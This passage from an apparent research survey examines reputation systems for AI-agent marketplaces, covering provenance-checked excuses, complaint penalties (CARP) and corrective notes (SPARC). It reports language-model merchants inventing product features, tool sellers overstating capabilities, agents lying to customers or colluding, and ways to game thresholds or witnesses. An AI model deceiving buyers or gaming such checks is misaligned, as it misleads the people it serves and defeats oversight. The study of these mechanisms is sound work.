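Barakat and colleagues later set out a framework that checks each provider's account against other providers' accounts (*A Reputation-based Framework for Honest Provenance Reporting*). After a job, the provider files a circumstance report in PROV, a standard format for recording how something came about. A PROV record links activities to the things they used or produced and to whoever was responsible, and can include times. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the format to the work of AI agents, so provider B could use something similar for its contract reviews.

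A program then splits the claim into the time and place, which determine who the witnesses are, and the event, which they need to confirm. If B says that the legal database was down on Tuesday afternoon, the witnesses are other providers that reported using it that afternoon. The program counts how many of them also reported an outage.

Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Corroboration via Provenance Patterns*, had worked out this method earlier. They measure a claim's reliability by the share of witnesses who confirm it, so three out of four is better than three out of fifteen. Witnesses may describe the same event in different words, so the program can widen its search in steps and give less weight to looser matches. Suppose two of eight witnesses reported an outage, and six reported a database fault of some kind. If an outage is one of three kinds of fault, the looser match can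 count for a third as much as the exact one:

(2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.375

The later framework uses a simpler rule in its simulation:

| Provider's report | Reliability |
|---|---|
| At least half of the witnesses confirm it | 0.9 |
| Fewer than half confirm it | 0.1 |
| The provider files no report | 0.5 |

This works best for events that many providers would notice. If the scan of a contract lacked pages 12 to 15, no other provider would know, and the rule doesn't cover a claim with no witnesses. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system in which the rater can record what went wrong and explain its rating. The client could use this to report the missing pages, if it is willing to admit that it sent a bad scan. But it wouldn't know whether B's database was down.

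The witnesses also need to be independent. If two providers use the same subcontractor and both report its delay, their reports amount to one piece of evidence. The 2017 paper suggests giving less weight to witnesses that depend on each other.

### From reports to a score

The framework adds four steps to an existing model such as FIRE or the Beta system:

1. Each rating keeps its usual weight, unless the provider claims a freak event. In that case, the program multiplies the weight by 0.1.
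2. The program calculates the reputation T from the weighted ratings, using the existing model's formula.
3. It calculates the average reliability of the provider's reports. Multiplying this by the existing model's own confidence gives the overall confidence F.
4. It combines T with the default score T₀ to get the final score S:

S = F × T + (1 − F) × T₀

With full confidence, S equals the provider's reputation. With none, S equals the default.

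In the delivery company example, the company has nine ratings of 0.9 and one of 0.1 from the day of the flood. This calculation assumes that the ratings are equally recent, the existing model's confidence is 1 and the default is 0.5. If the company reports truthfully on every job and the witnesses agree, T is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/9.1, or 0.89, and F is 0.9, so the final score is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the company reports nothing, T is 0.82 and F is 0.5, so the final score is 0.66.

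Most of this difference comes from routine reports that nothing unusual happened. The company would score 0.71 if it reported only the flood and 0.78 if it reported only the nine ordinary jobs.

Asking about more circumstances pulls every score towards the default. The full framework also covers subcontractors and employers, and it multiplies the reliabilities for the three types, so confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, even if witnesses confirm everything. If the flood is still the only circumstance that affects the weights, the truthful company would score 0.79, below its plain average of 0.82, and the silent one would score 0.54.

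### A false excuse that works without being believed

The first step reduces a rating's weight as soon as the provider claims an event, even if the witnesses contradict the claim. Suppose the company's one failure happened on an ordinary day, and it has reported truthfully on the other nine jobs. The table compares the reports the company could make about the failed job. The second column uses the framework's formulas, and the third shows what would happen if only confirmed events reduced the weight.

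| Report on the failed job | Score under the framework | Score if only confirmed events count |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing unusual happened" (true) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| No report | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| "There was a flood" (witnesses disagree) | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The company does best by telling a lie that nobody believes, which lowers its confidence slightly but removes nearly all the effect of the bad rating. A worse provider, with five ordinary failures in ten jobs, gains even more. It would score 0.66 by blaming floods for all five failures, compared with 0.50 by telling the truth.

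Barakat and colleagues added confidence to the score to discourage false excuses, but the good providers in their simulation performed badly only during freak events, so they had no ordinary failures to excuse.

Counting only confirmed events would remove the reward for lying, but it would also hurt an honest provider whose problem other providers didn't confirm. If a flood blocked only this company's street and other providers nearby reported a normal day, the company would score 0.76 if it told the truth and 0.78 if it kept quiet.

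Neither version rewards admitting fault much. Reporting that "nothing unusual happened" implies that the company was at fault, and it raises the score by only about 0.01 over silence. Unlike CONFESS, the framework has no separate way to deal with a provider that deliberately skimps.

### Weak providers and the default score

Honest reports raise confidence, which moves the final score towards the provider's real reputation. That helps a provider only if its reputation is better than the default. Consider a weak provider with a reputation of 0.3 that makes the same kind of report on every job. These scores come from the formula, not from the simulation:

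| Reports | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True, and witnesses confirm them | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| False, and witnesses contradict them | 0.1 | 0.48 |

Barakat and colleagues recognise that honesty makes a poor reputation count for more. They argue that lying wouldn't necessarily help a weak provider, because the default is normally low enough that clients would still prefer a good one. The numbers support this when good providers are plentiful. A weak provider can't score above 0.5 however much it lies, while an honest good provider scores 0.85. Lying therefore brings the weak provider no extra clients, and because filing reports costs money, it does better by not filing any.

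The argument is weaker if the good providers are busy or expensive, because weak providers then compete with each other and the one whose reports nobody believes ranks first.

A lower default score would correct the ranking. With a default of 0.2, the same weak provider would score 0.29 if it were honest, 0.25 if it stayed silent and 0.21 if it lied. But a newcomer would start at 0.2, below a provider that clients already know is bad.

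*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a system that ranks researchers. If newcomers started in the middle of the ranking, about half of the honest accounts would benefit from starting again under a new identity. Starting newcomers lower would tempt fewer people to do this but, as with SPORAS, would penalise honest newcomers. Rankings also depend on how the system fills in missing information. One version placed an inactive newcomer at the 89th percentile, above an established strong researcher at the 75th. After corrections, the newcomer was at the 27th.

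A designer could start newcomers at 0.5 but pull providers with unreliable reports towards 0.2. The weak provider would then do best under its existing name by reporting honestly. But it would still score only 0.29, so its owner could gain more by registering it again at 0.5. Honest reporting would be the better choice for this provider only if new identities were expensive enough.

### What simulated providers learned to report

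Barakat and colleagues tested the framework with 50 good providers, 50 less good ones and 100 clients. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds each. In every round, a freak event struck one of four routes, and each provider had a one in four chance of being on that route. Providers could tell the truth, lie or say nothing, and they learned by trial and error which choice was most profitable.

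A provider earned 1 unit for each job and lost 0.3 units for each report, whether true or false, but staying silent carried no penalty. A provider that reported on every job therefore had to do about 43% more jobs to earn as much as it would by staying silent.

With FIRE as the existing model, good providers learned the following:

| Rule | After an ordinary job | After a freak event |
|---|---|---|
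| FIRE alone | Say nothing | Say nothing |
| Lower weight for freak events | Say nothing | Sometimes report it, sometimes say nothing |
| Lower weight and confidence | Report the truth | Report the truth |

FIRE alone does not use the reports, so providers waste money by filing them. Lower weights give providers a reason to report floods but not ordinary days. Even after a flood, some good providers ranked high enough to get work without reporting it. Only the full framework led providers to usually report truthfully in both situations. The results were similar with the Beta system.

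Weaker providers learned to say nothing under the full framework. Barakat and colleagues consider this acceptable, because clients seldom choose these providers and their silence doesn't distort the checks on others. If nearly all good providers report and nearly all weak ones don't, a router could treat silence as a warning. But the formula moves a silent provider's score towards the default, which raises the score of a weak provider.

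The simulated providers also valued a reward in the next round only 1% as much as an immediate one, so the results may not apply to a firm that plans years ahead.

The results show what providers reported, but not how much clients gained from the reports. The simulation included only one circumstance, the freak event, and taking it into account had improved clients' results by just 1.1% in Miles and Griffiths's test. Barakat and colleagues also left out the cost of checking the reports. A marketplace would need to know whether better choices of provider are worth that cost plus the 0.3 per report.

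### When the witnesses lie

Barakat and colleagues then replaced some of the good providers with attackers. The simplest attackers did competent work but always reported the opposite of the truth. Honest providers began to give up reporting ordinary days once attackers exceeded about 20% of all providers. After freak events, they kept reporting honestly until attackers reached about 64%.

On an ordinary day, the only reward for honesty is greater confidence, which lying witnesses can take away. After a flood, the provider also benefits because its bad rating counts for less. The framework lowers the rating's weight even when witnesses disagree, which rewards false excuses but also gives honest providers some protection against lying witnesses.

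Attackers did more damage when they coordinated. In one attack, they denied real floods that had affected their competitors but reported honestly on some other routes. This kept their own scores high, so clients hired them more often and they served as witnesses more often. Honest providers stopped reporting floods when about 30% of providers were attackers.

Another group did bad work on three of the four routes and blamed freak events, but tried to do good work and reported honestly on the fourth. Their reputations rose, but not enough to compete with good providers. Still, the lower weights can hide a lot of bad work. Suppose a provider earns the ratings from the earlier example, 0.1 on three quarters of its jobs and 0.9 on the rest. Its plain average is 0.30, but blaming floods for all the bad jobs raises its reputation to 0.72, almost as high as the 0.74 of an honest provider that fails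 on one job in five.

The difference between the two providers' final scores then comes from confidence. The first provider scores 0.56 if the witnesses contradict its excuses, compared with 0.72 for the honest one. If enough of the witnesses are its accomplices, it scores 0.69.

Changing identity every 50 rounds gave attackers little benefit. This was a fairly mild test, because the attackers were competent and their scores usually stayed close to the default of 0.5. Barakat and colleagues didn't let weak providers change identity, although under the formula those providers seem to have the most to gain from it.

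The framework has some protection against fake accounts, since a provider can act as a witness only if a client has hired it. An attacker therefore has to win real work with each account. A marketplace that handles payments could enforce this rule. Enforcing it would be harder on ERC-8004, where almost none of the ratings came with proof of payment or a link to a task.

Even without attackers, a majority can be wrong about what happened to one provider. Peer prediction instead rewards reports that help predict what other participants will report, not simply those that match the majority. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested it on language models' answers. It worked better when deceptive participants were in the minority, but could still detect deception when they were the majority. Collusion sometimes remained a problem. Peer prediction needs other participants with relevant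 information, so it wouldn't help B prove that its own server had crashed.

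## Penalising false product claims without knowing the truth

The checks in the previous section work only if other providers were affected by the same event. A merchant's claim that a jacket is waterproof involves no such event, and a marketplace can't test every jacket itself. But it does receive complaints from dissatisfied buyers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty that uses only those complaints.

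The providers in the study are language-model merchants that write product listings from incomplete information. An honest merchant leaves out any feature it can't confirm, so its listing has visible gaps that a dishonest merchant would fill with unconfirmed claims.

### How merchants fill the gaps

Yang and colleagues built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 brands, covering about 794,000 products. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and all of its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The simulator held the full record and calculated the share of added features that were false. A correct guess didn't count as false.

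Merchants invented little when their product was distinctive and much more when many rivals sold nearly the same thing. In crowded markets, telling them to be honest helped only somewhat. The ranges in this table cover four models and, in the last column, six wordings of the honesty instruction:

| Competitive pressure in the prompt | False additions, no honesty instruction | False additions, with an honesty instruction |
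|---|---|---|
| Beat rivals on attractiveness | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Match every feature that rivals list | 65–88% | 52–83% |

The wordings included a polite request, a strict ban, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. The only one that made a large difference was a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a lower reputation. When the models were under pressure to beat rivals, the warning lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it stayed at 72% for Llama 3.3 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B.

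These prompts strongly discouraged honesty. One told merchants that their "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors, and the other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily read as applying to the honesty instruction. The figures show how these models handle conflicting instructions, but they are weaker evidence of how a merchant would behave if its owner simply asked it to sell well and be honest.

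Model buyers usually chose product listings with invented features over listings without them. Yang and colleagues showed the buyers two listings for the same product, only one of which had invented features. Llama chose that listing almost every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini chose it at least 95% of the time. Gemma chose it least often, at 80% with one invented feature and 90–99% with several.

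The buyers saw only the listings and prices, not ratings, and could not ask questions. If both listings were true, the product with the longer one would be the better buy, so the result shows that these models take claims at face value, much as routers did with boastful tool descriptions. At equal reputation, an honest merchant that omits a detail from its listing will lose most of its sales to one that supplies it.

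### A penalty that forgives the first few complaints

Suppose a marketplace simply lowers a merchant's reputation in proportion to its complaints. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so honest merchants lose reputation too. Buyers also question a trusted merchant's claims less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints when a merchant with a high rating tells it. Yang and colleagues designed CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) to fix both problems. After each round, a merchant loses:

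P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

- D is the share of its buyers who complained.
- τ is the complaint rate that the marketplace forgives.
- r is its current reputation, from 0 to 1, which buyers and merchants see as zero to five stars.
- λ sets how much faster the penalty grows for trusted merchants.
- c is the overall strength of the penalty.

The marketplace sets τ a little above the rate of mistaken complaints. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complained, so adding a 50% margin gives τ = 0.075. A real marketplace wouldn't know this rate, so Yang and colleagues would estimate it from the merchants with the fewest complaints. This works as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. That may not be true in a market full of merchants like the four they tested, and the marketplace would then have to use an even smaller group with few complaints or find the rate some other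 way.

*Reputation mechanism design in online trading environments with pure moral hazard* shows that even the best reputation system falls short of full efficiency by an amount that depends on how often cooperative sellers get unfair bad ratings. *Analyzing the economic efficiency of eBay-like online reputation reporting mechanisms* found that buyers who rate sellers leniently need to judge sellers' records more strictly. CARP follows the same logic by ignoring complaints up to τ and multiplying the rest.

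The value of λ comes from how quickly complaints dry up as a merchant gains trust:

λ = (chance that a misled buyer complains at r = 0) / (the same chance at r = 1) − 1

If 92% of misled buyers complained about a merchant with no reputation and 20% complained about one with a perfect score, λ would be 0.92/0.20 − 1 = 3.6. Yang and colleagues used this value, and a search over many settings gave a similar one. But the marketplace can't tell which buyers were misled, so it can't measure these two rates from complaints and has to assume them or pay for audits.

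Sales on eBay suggest that reputation makes unverified claims more believable. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, studied 960,029 listings of Pokémon cards. Sellers described the card's condition themselves in 33% of listings, paid an outside firm to grade it in 4%, and made no claim in 63%. A better reputation raised the price premium for sellers' own descriptions, but not for professional grades. Kido and Ohtsubo explain this with a model in which a reputable seller loses more from a false claim, so buyers have more reason to believe what that seller says. The data don't show which claims were false, so the study can't confirm that reputable sellers lied less.

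### One round for an honest and a lying merchant

Suppose two merchants start with a perfect reputation. One is honest, and the other misleads half of its buyers with invented features. As before, 20% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain. For simplicity, c is 1.

| | Honest merchant | Lying merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate D | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 |
| Complaints above τ = 0.075 | 0 | 0.05 |
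| Penalty | 0 | 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23 |
| New reputation | 1.00 (5 stars) | 0.77 (3.85 stars) |

Each round, an agent's reputation also recovers by a fixed share of the remaining gap to a full score. If that share is 20%, an agent that stops lying needs seven rounds to get back above 0.95.

A flat penalty would need a strength of 1.84 to take the same 0.23 from the liar, and at that strength it would also take 0.09 from the honest merchant every round. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, the honest merchant's reputation would then settle at about 0.54, or 2.7 stars.

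The extra severity for trusted merchants doesn't fully make up for the missing complaints. A merchant with no reputation that misled half of its buyers would have a complaint rate of 0.485 and a penalty of 0.41, nearly twice the trusted liar's penalty. The gap remains because λ corrects for the drop in complaints, but ignoring the first 7.5 percentage points of the complaint rate removes more than half of the trusted liar's complaints and only a small part of the unknown merchant's.

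Forgiveness also protects large merchants better than small ones. Mistaken complaints will almost never push an honest merchant with 1,000 buyers in a round over its limit of 75. An honest merchant with 20 buyers goes over the limit when two complain, which happens in about one round in four. Most rated agents on ERC-8004 have a single rater, so their complaint rate would be either 0% or 100%.

### What each rule costs honest merchants

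Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other penalties in markets of 30 merchants. The Beta score averages a merchant's whole history. EWMA gives more weight to recent complaints, and CUSUM adds up excess complaints and acts when the total crosses a threshold.

| Rule | Sales that an honest merchant keeps |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta, EWMA or CUSUM | 96% |
| Flat penalty (c = 3) | 91% |
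| CARP without forgiveness | 89% |

CARP without forgiveness does worst because it multiplies every mistaken complaint against a merchant with a good reputation. In the example above, the honest merchant would lose 0.23 a round, as much as the liar loses under the full rule.

CARP also gave the best buyer welfare of any rule with all four models. Yang and colleagues calculate welfare by subtracting two losses from zero: the share of buyers whom false claims misled into a different choice, and the share of sales that honest merchants lost to mistaken complaints. A marketplace with access to the truth would score zero. Part of CARP's lead is built into the measure, since a rule that costs honest merchants 4% of their sales loses 0.04 for that alone. CUSUM did worse partly because merchants could keep lying until the complaints against them crossed its threshold.

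In these tests, every merchant also received a written note whenever its reputation fell. The comparison between rules is still fair, but the results don't show how well CARP would work without the note.

### The note that changed merchants' behaviour

A merchant may not connect a lower rating with the features it invented. Yang and colleagues therefore added SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), a short message that the system inserts only after rounds in which the merchant's reputation fell. It tells the merchant that its score and sales dropped because of something it changed, and ends with "Reverse that specific change this round." It doesn't mention honesty or name the false feature.

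A second version stays in the prompt after a merchant's reputation first falls. Without it, merchants removed their false claims, recovered their reputation, and then started inventing features again.

To find out what caused the change, Yang and colleagues ran four groups over six rounds. In two groups, a placebo note prompted the merchant to think about its wording and workflow. The placebo was about as long as the SPARC note used in the fourth group and arrived in the same rounds.

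| Group | Penalty for complaints | Note | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | Starting point |
| B | None | Placebo | Almost none compared with A |
| C | CARP | Placebo | Almost none compared with B |
| D | CARP | SPARC | Fell by 17 to 62 percentage points compared with B |

The group D figures are for the version that stays in the prompt. The two models that made false claims most often changed most, with false additions falling to 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

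The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote, even though they could see their star rating fall. Without the note, CARP protects buyers mainly by sending them to other merchants.

Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they stopped lying only when it lost them sales. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the SPARC note is an instruction, and a merchant that obeyed it would also remove its latest false claim. A fifth group could have received the same note at the same times without any penalty. If its false claims had fallen just as much, obedience would explain the result.

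The analysis of the merchants' stated reasons has a similar problem. Under the penalty, merchants blamed a fall in reputation on their own claims in 62% to 80% of their explanations, but the note had just told them that their changes were to blame. A more useful comparison is with merchants whose prompt explained in every round how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. They often gave the same reasons, yet about half of their additions were still false, compared with 6% to 31% with SPARC. Telling a merchant to undo a particular change seems to work better than explaining the rule to it.

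A marketplace could send the note with the new star rating, so merchants' owners wouldn't need to install it. But the note is based on the assumption that the latest change caused the complaints. A small honest merchant with two mistaken complaints might have just added a true feature, and the marketplace would be telling it to remove that feature.

### When complaints can't be told from noise

A clever merchant can make just enough false claims to keep the complaints against it at τ. Yang and colleagues calculate that it would mislead about 2.3% of buyers under their standard assumptions. This rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints quadruple to 20%.

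Trusted merchants can mislead a larger share of their buyers without penalty. In the earlier example, where 20% of the buyers misled by a top-rated merchant complain, the merchant could mislead about 17% of its buyers without being penalised (0.17 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.05 ≈ 0.075).

The four models were poor at finding this limit. When Yang and colleagues told them to stay just under the forgiven rate, 47% to 77% of their additions were false. Their reputations collapsed, although they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP. The models didn't know the exact value of τ, and a more capable model might work it out from changes in its rating.

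CARP fails completely when misled buyers complain no more often than τ. This could easily happen in contract review. If only 5% of provider B's clients notice a missed clause and complain, and 5% of satisfied clients complain by mistake, B's complaint rate is 5% whether its reviews are good or useless. Yang and colleagues say the remedy is a better complaint signal. For contracts, that might mean paying for second opinions on a sample of reviews, which is close to checking the truth.

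Their simulation also left out merchants that work together. A group of rivals could file false complaints to push an honest merchant over τ, and the extra severity for trusted merchants would make this attack most effective against the best-rated ones. The study also did not examine merchants that abandon a bad rating and return under a new name.

### Newer models selling real tools

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the CARP or SPARC experiments with newer ones. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Toolflation*. They took 20 real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and recorded which questions each could answer. Agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds to attract buyer agents. The researchers told the rewriting agents to get selected more often, without mentioning honesty or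 exaggeration.

All five seller models added claims about data that their tools usually didn't return. For four of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem stayed small, and buyers did about as well as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much worse. By the end, its Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that contradicted the sample output the seller had seen. The descriptions became so alike that buyers mostly chose whichever tool was listed first, and the share of Amazon questions they got answered fell from 89% to about 30%.

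Adding one sentence that told Gemini sellers to describe only what their tool returned cut these claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description, and buyers' success rose from 41% to 94%. This is a much better result than Yang and colleagues got from honesty instructions, possibly because nothing else in the prompt conflicted with the added sentence. Tang and colleagues didn't test it alongside stronger pressure to sell. For GPT-5.6 Sol, neither the honesty sentence nor a warning that revenue depended on being selected made much difference.

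One tool, a database of sellers' contact details, couldn't answer any of the Amazon questions. Buyers ignored it while its description was accurate. When its Gemini seller copied the description of a product-data tool, the database won up to 53 of 360 selections in a round. The seller twice went back to an accurate description, and both times the selections stopped until the seller copied the other tools' descriptions again.

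These buyers saw no ratings and filed no complaints, so the experiment doesn't show whether CARP would have stopped the seller. A marketplace for tools also has a simpler option. It can run each tool and publish its output, as Tang and colleagues recommend.

Other recent tests find large differences between models. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checked that each of 18 customer-service models knew what a customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to deny the claim. Some models rarely lied, while others lied in several industries. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing vending-machine agents as deceptive, manipulative, threatening or collusive, though nobody had told the agents to behave that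 way. The better-performing models were no more honest. A marketplace therefore can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

### Paying merchants that admit a gap

CARP protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints, but it does not reward them for disclosing a product's limits. A merchant that writes "not tested for waterproofing" gets the same zero penalty as one whose product has every feature. The first merchant benefits only if its lying rivals lose enough reputation that buyers stop preferring their longer listings.

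A rating can directly reward a seller for admitting that a product is poor. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of refurbished phones whose rating rises whenever it truthfully describes a phone as poor. The seller loses that sale but gains trust for the next one. Its rating falls only when a buyer detects a lie. If the seller lies about half of its poor phones and buyers detect 40% of the lies, its rating settles at 0.71, above its actual honesty rate of 0.5.

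Sellers in a real market could easily exploit this reward by listing worthless phones just to collect credit for admitting they are poor. Nobody would buy those phones, so nobody would check the descriptions. The model rules this out by assigning each phone's quality at random.

If the marketplace can measure quality, it can reward accurate claims instead. *LLM eBay* (2026) proposes a marketplace for specialised language models where sellers report a model's quality before the marketplace tests it, and their score falls with the square of the error. As with the models trained to state their confidence, an honest report gets the highest score on average, so a seller with a weak model has a reason to say so. This holds only if sellers don't tailor their models to the test or collude. Jurca and Faltings describe an older auction rule, called Goodwill Hunting, in which the marketplace corrects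 sellers' claims so that any gain from exaggerating is later cancelled. Under this rule, sellers are indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

Sellers can also back their claims with money. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, let GPT-4o sellers attach a deposit to a listing, which the buyer could collect if the product was worse than advertised. Sales of falsely described products fell from 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 with deposits, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Under simulated price wars, deposits hardly reduced deception and the gain was smaller. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, had earlier found that such deposits reduced deception in an experiment with 250 people.

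Deposits deter false claims more easily when the seller can supply a good product. In Lei and colleagues' market, a seller earned $4 from honestly selling a good product, $1 from honestly selling a poor one, and $6 from passing off a poor product as good. Sellers lost an $8 deposit if a buyer successfully challenged a false claim. A seller that can supply the good product earns more on average by being honest once buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of false claims, because 6 − 8 × 0.25 = 4. For a seller with only the poor product, that share rises to five eighths.
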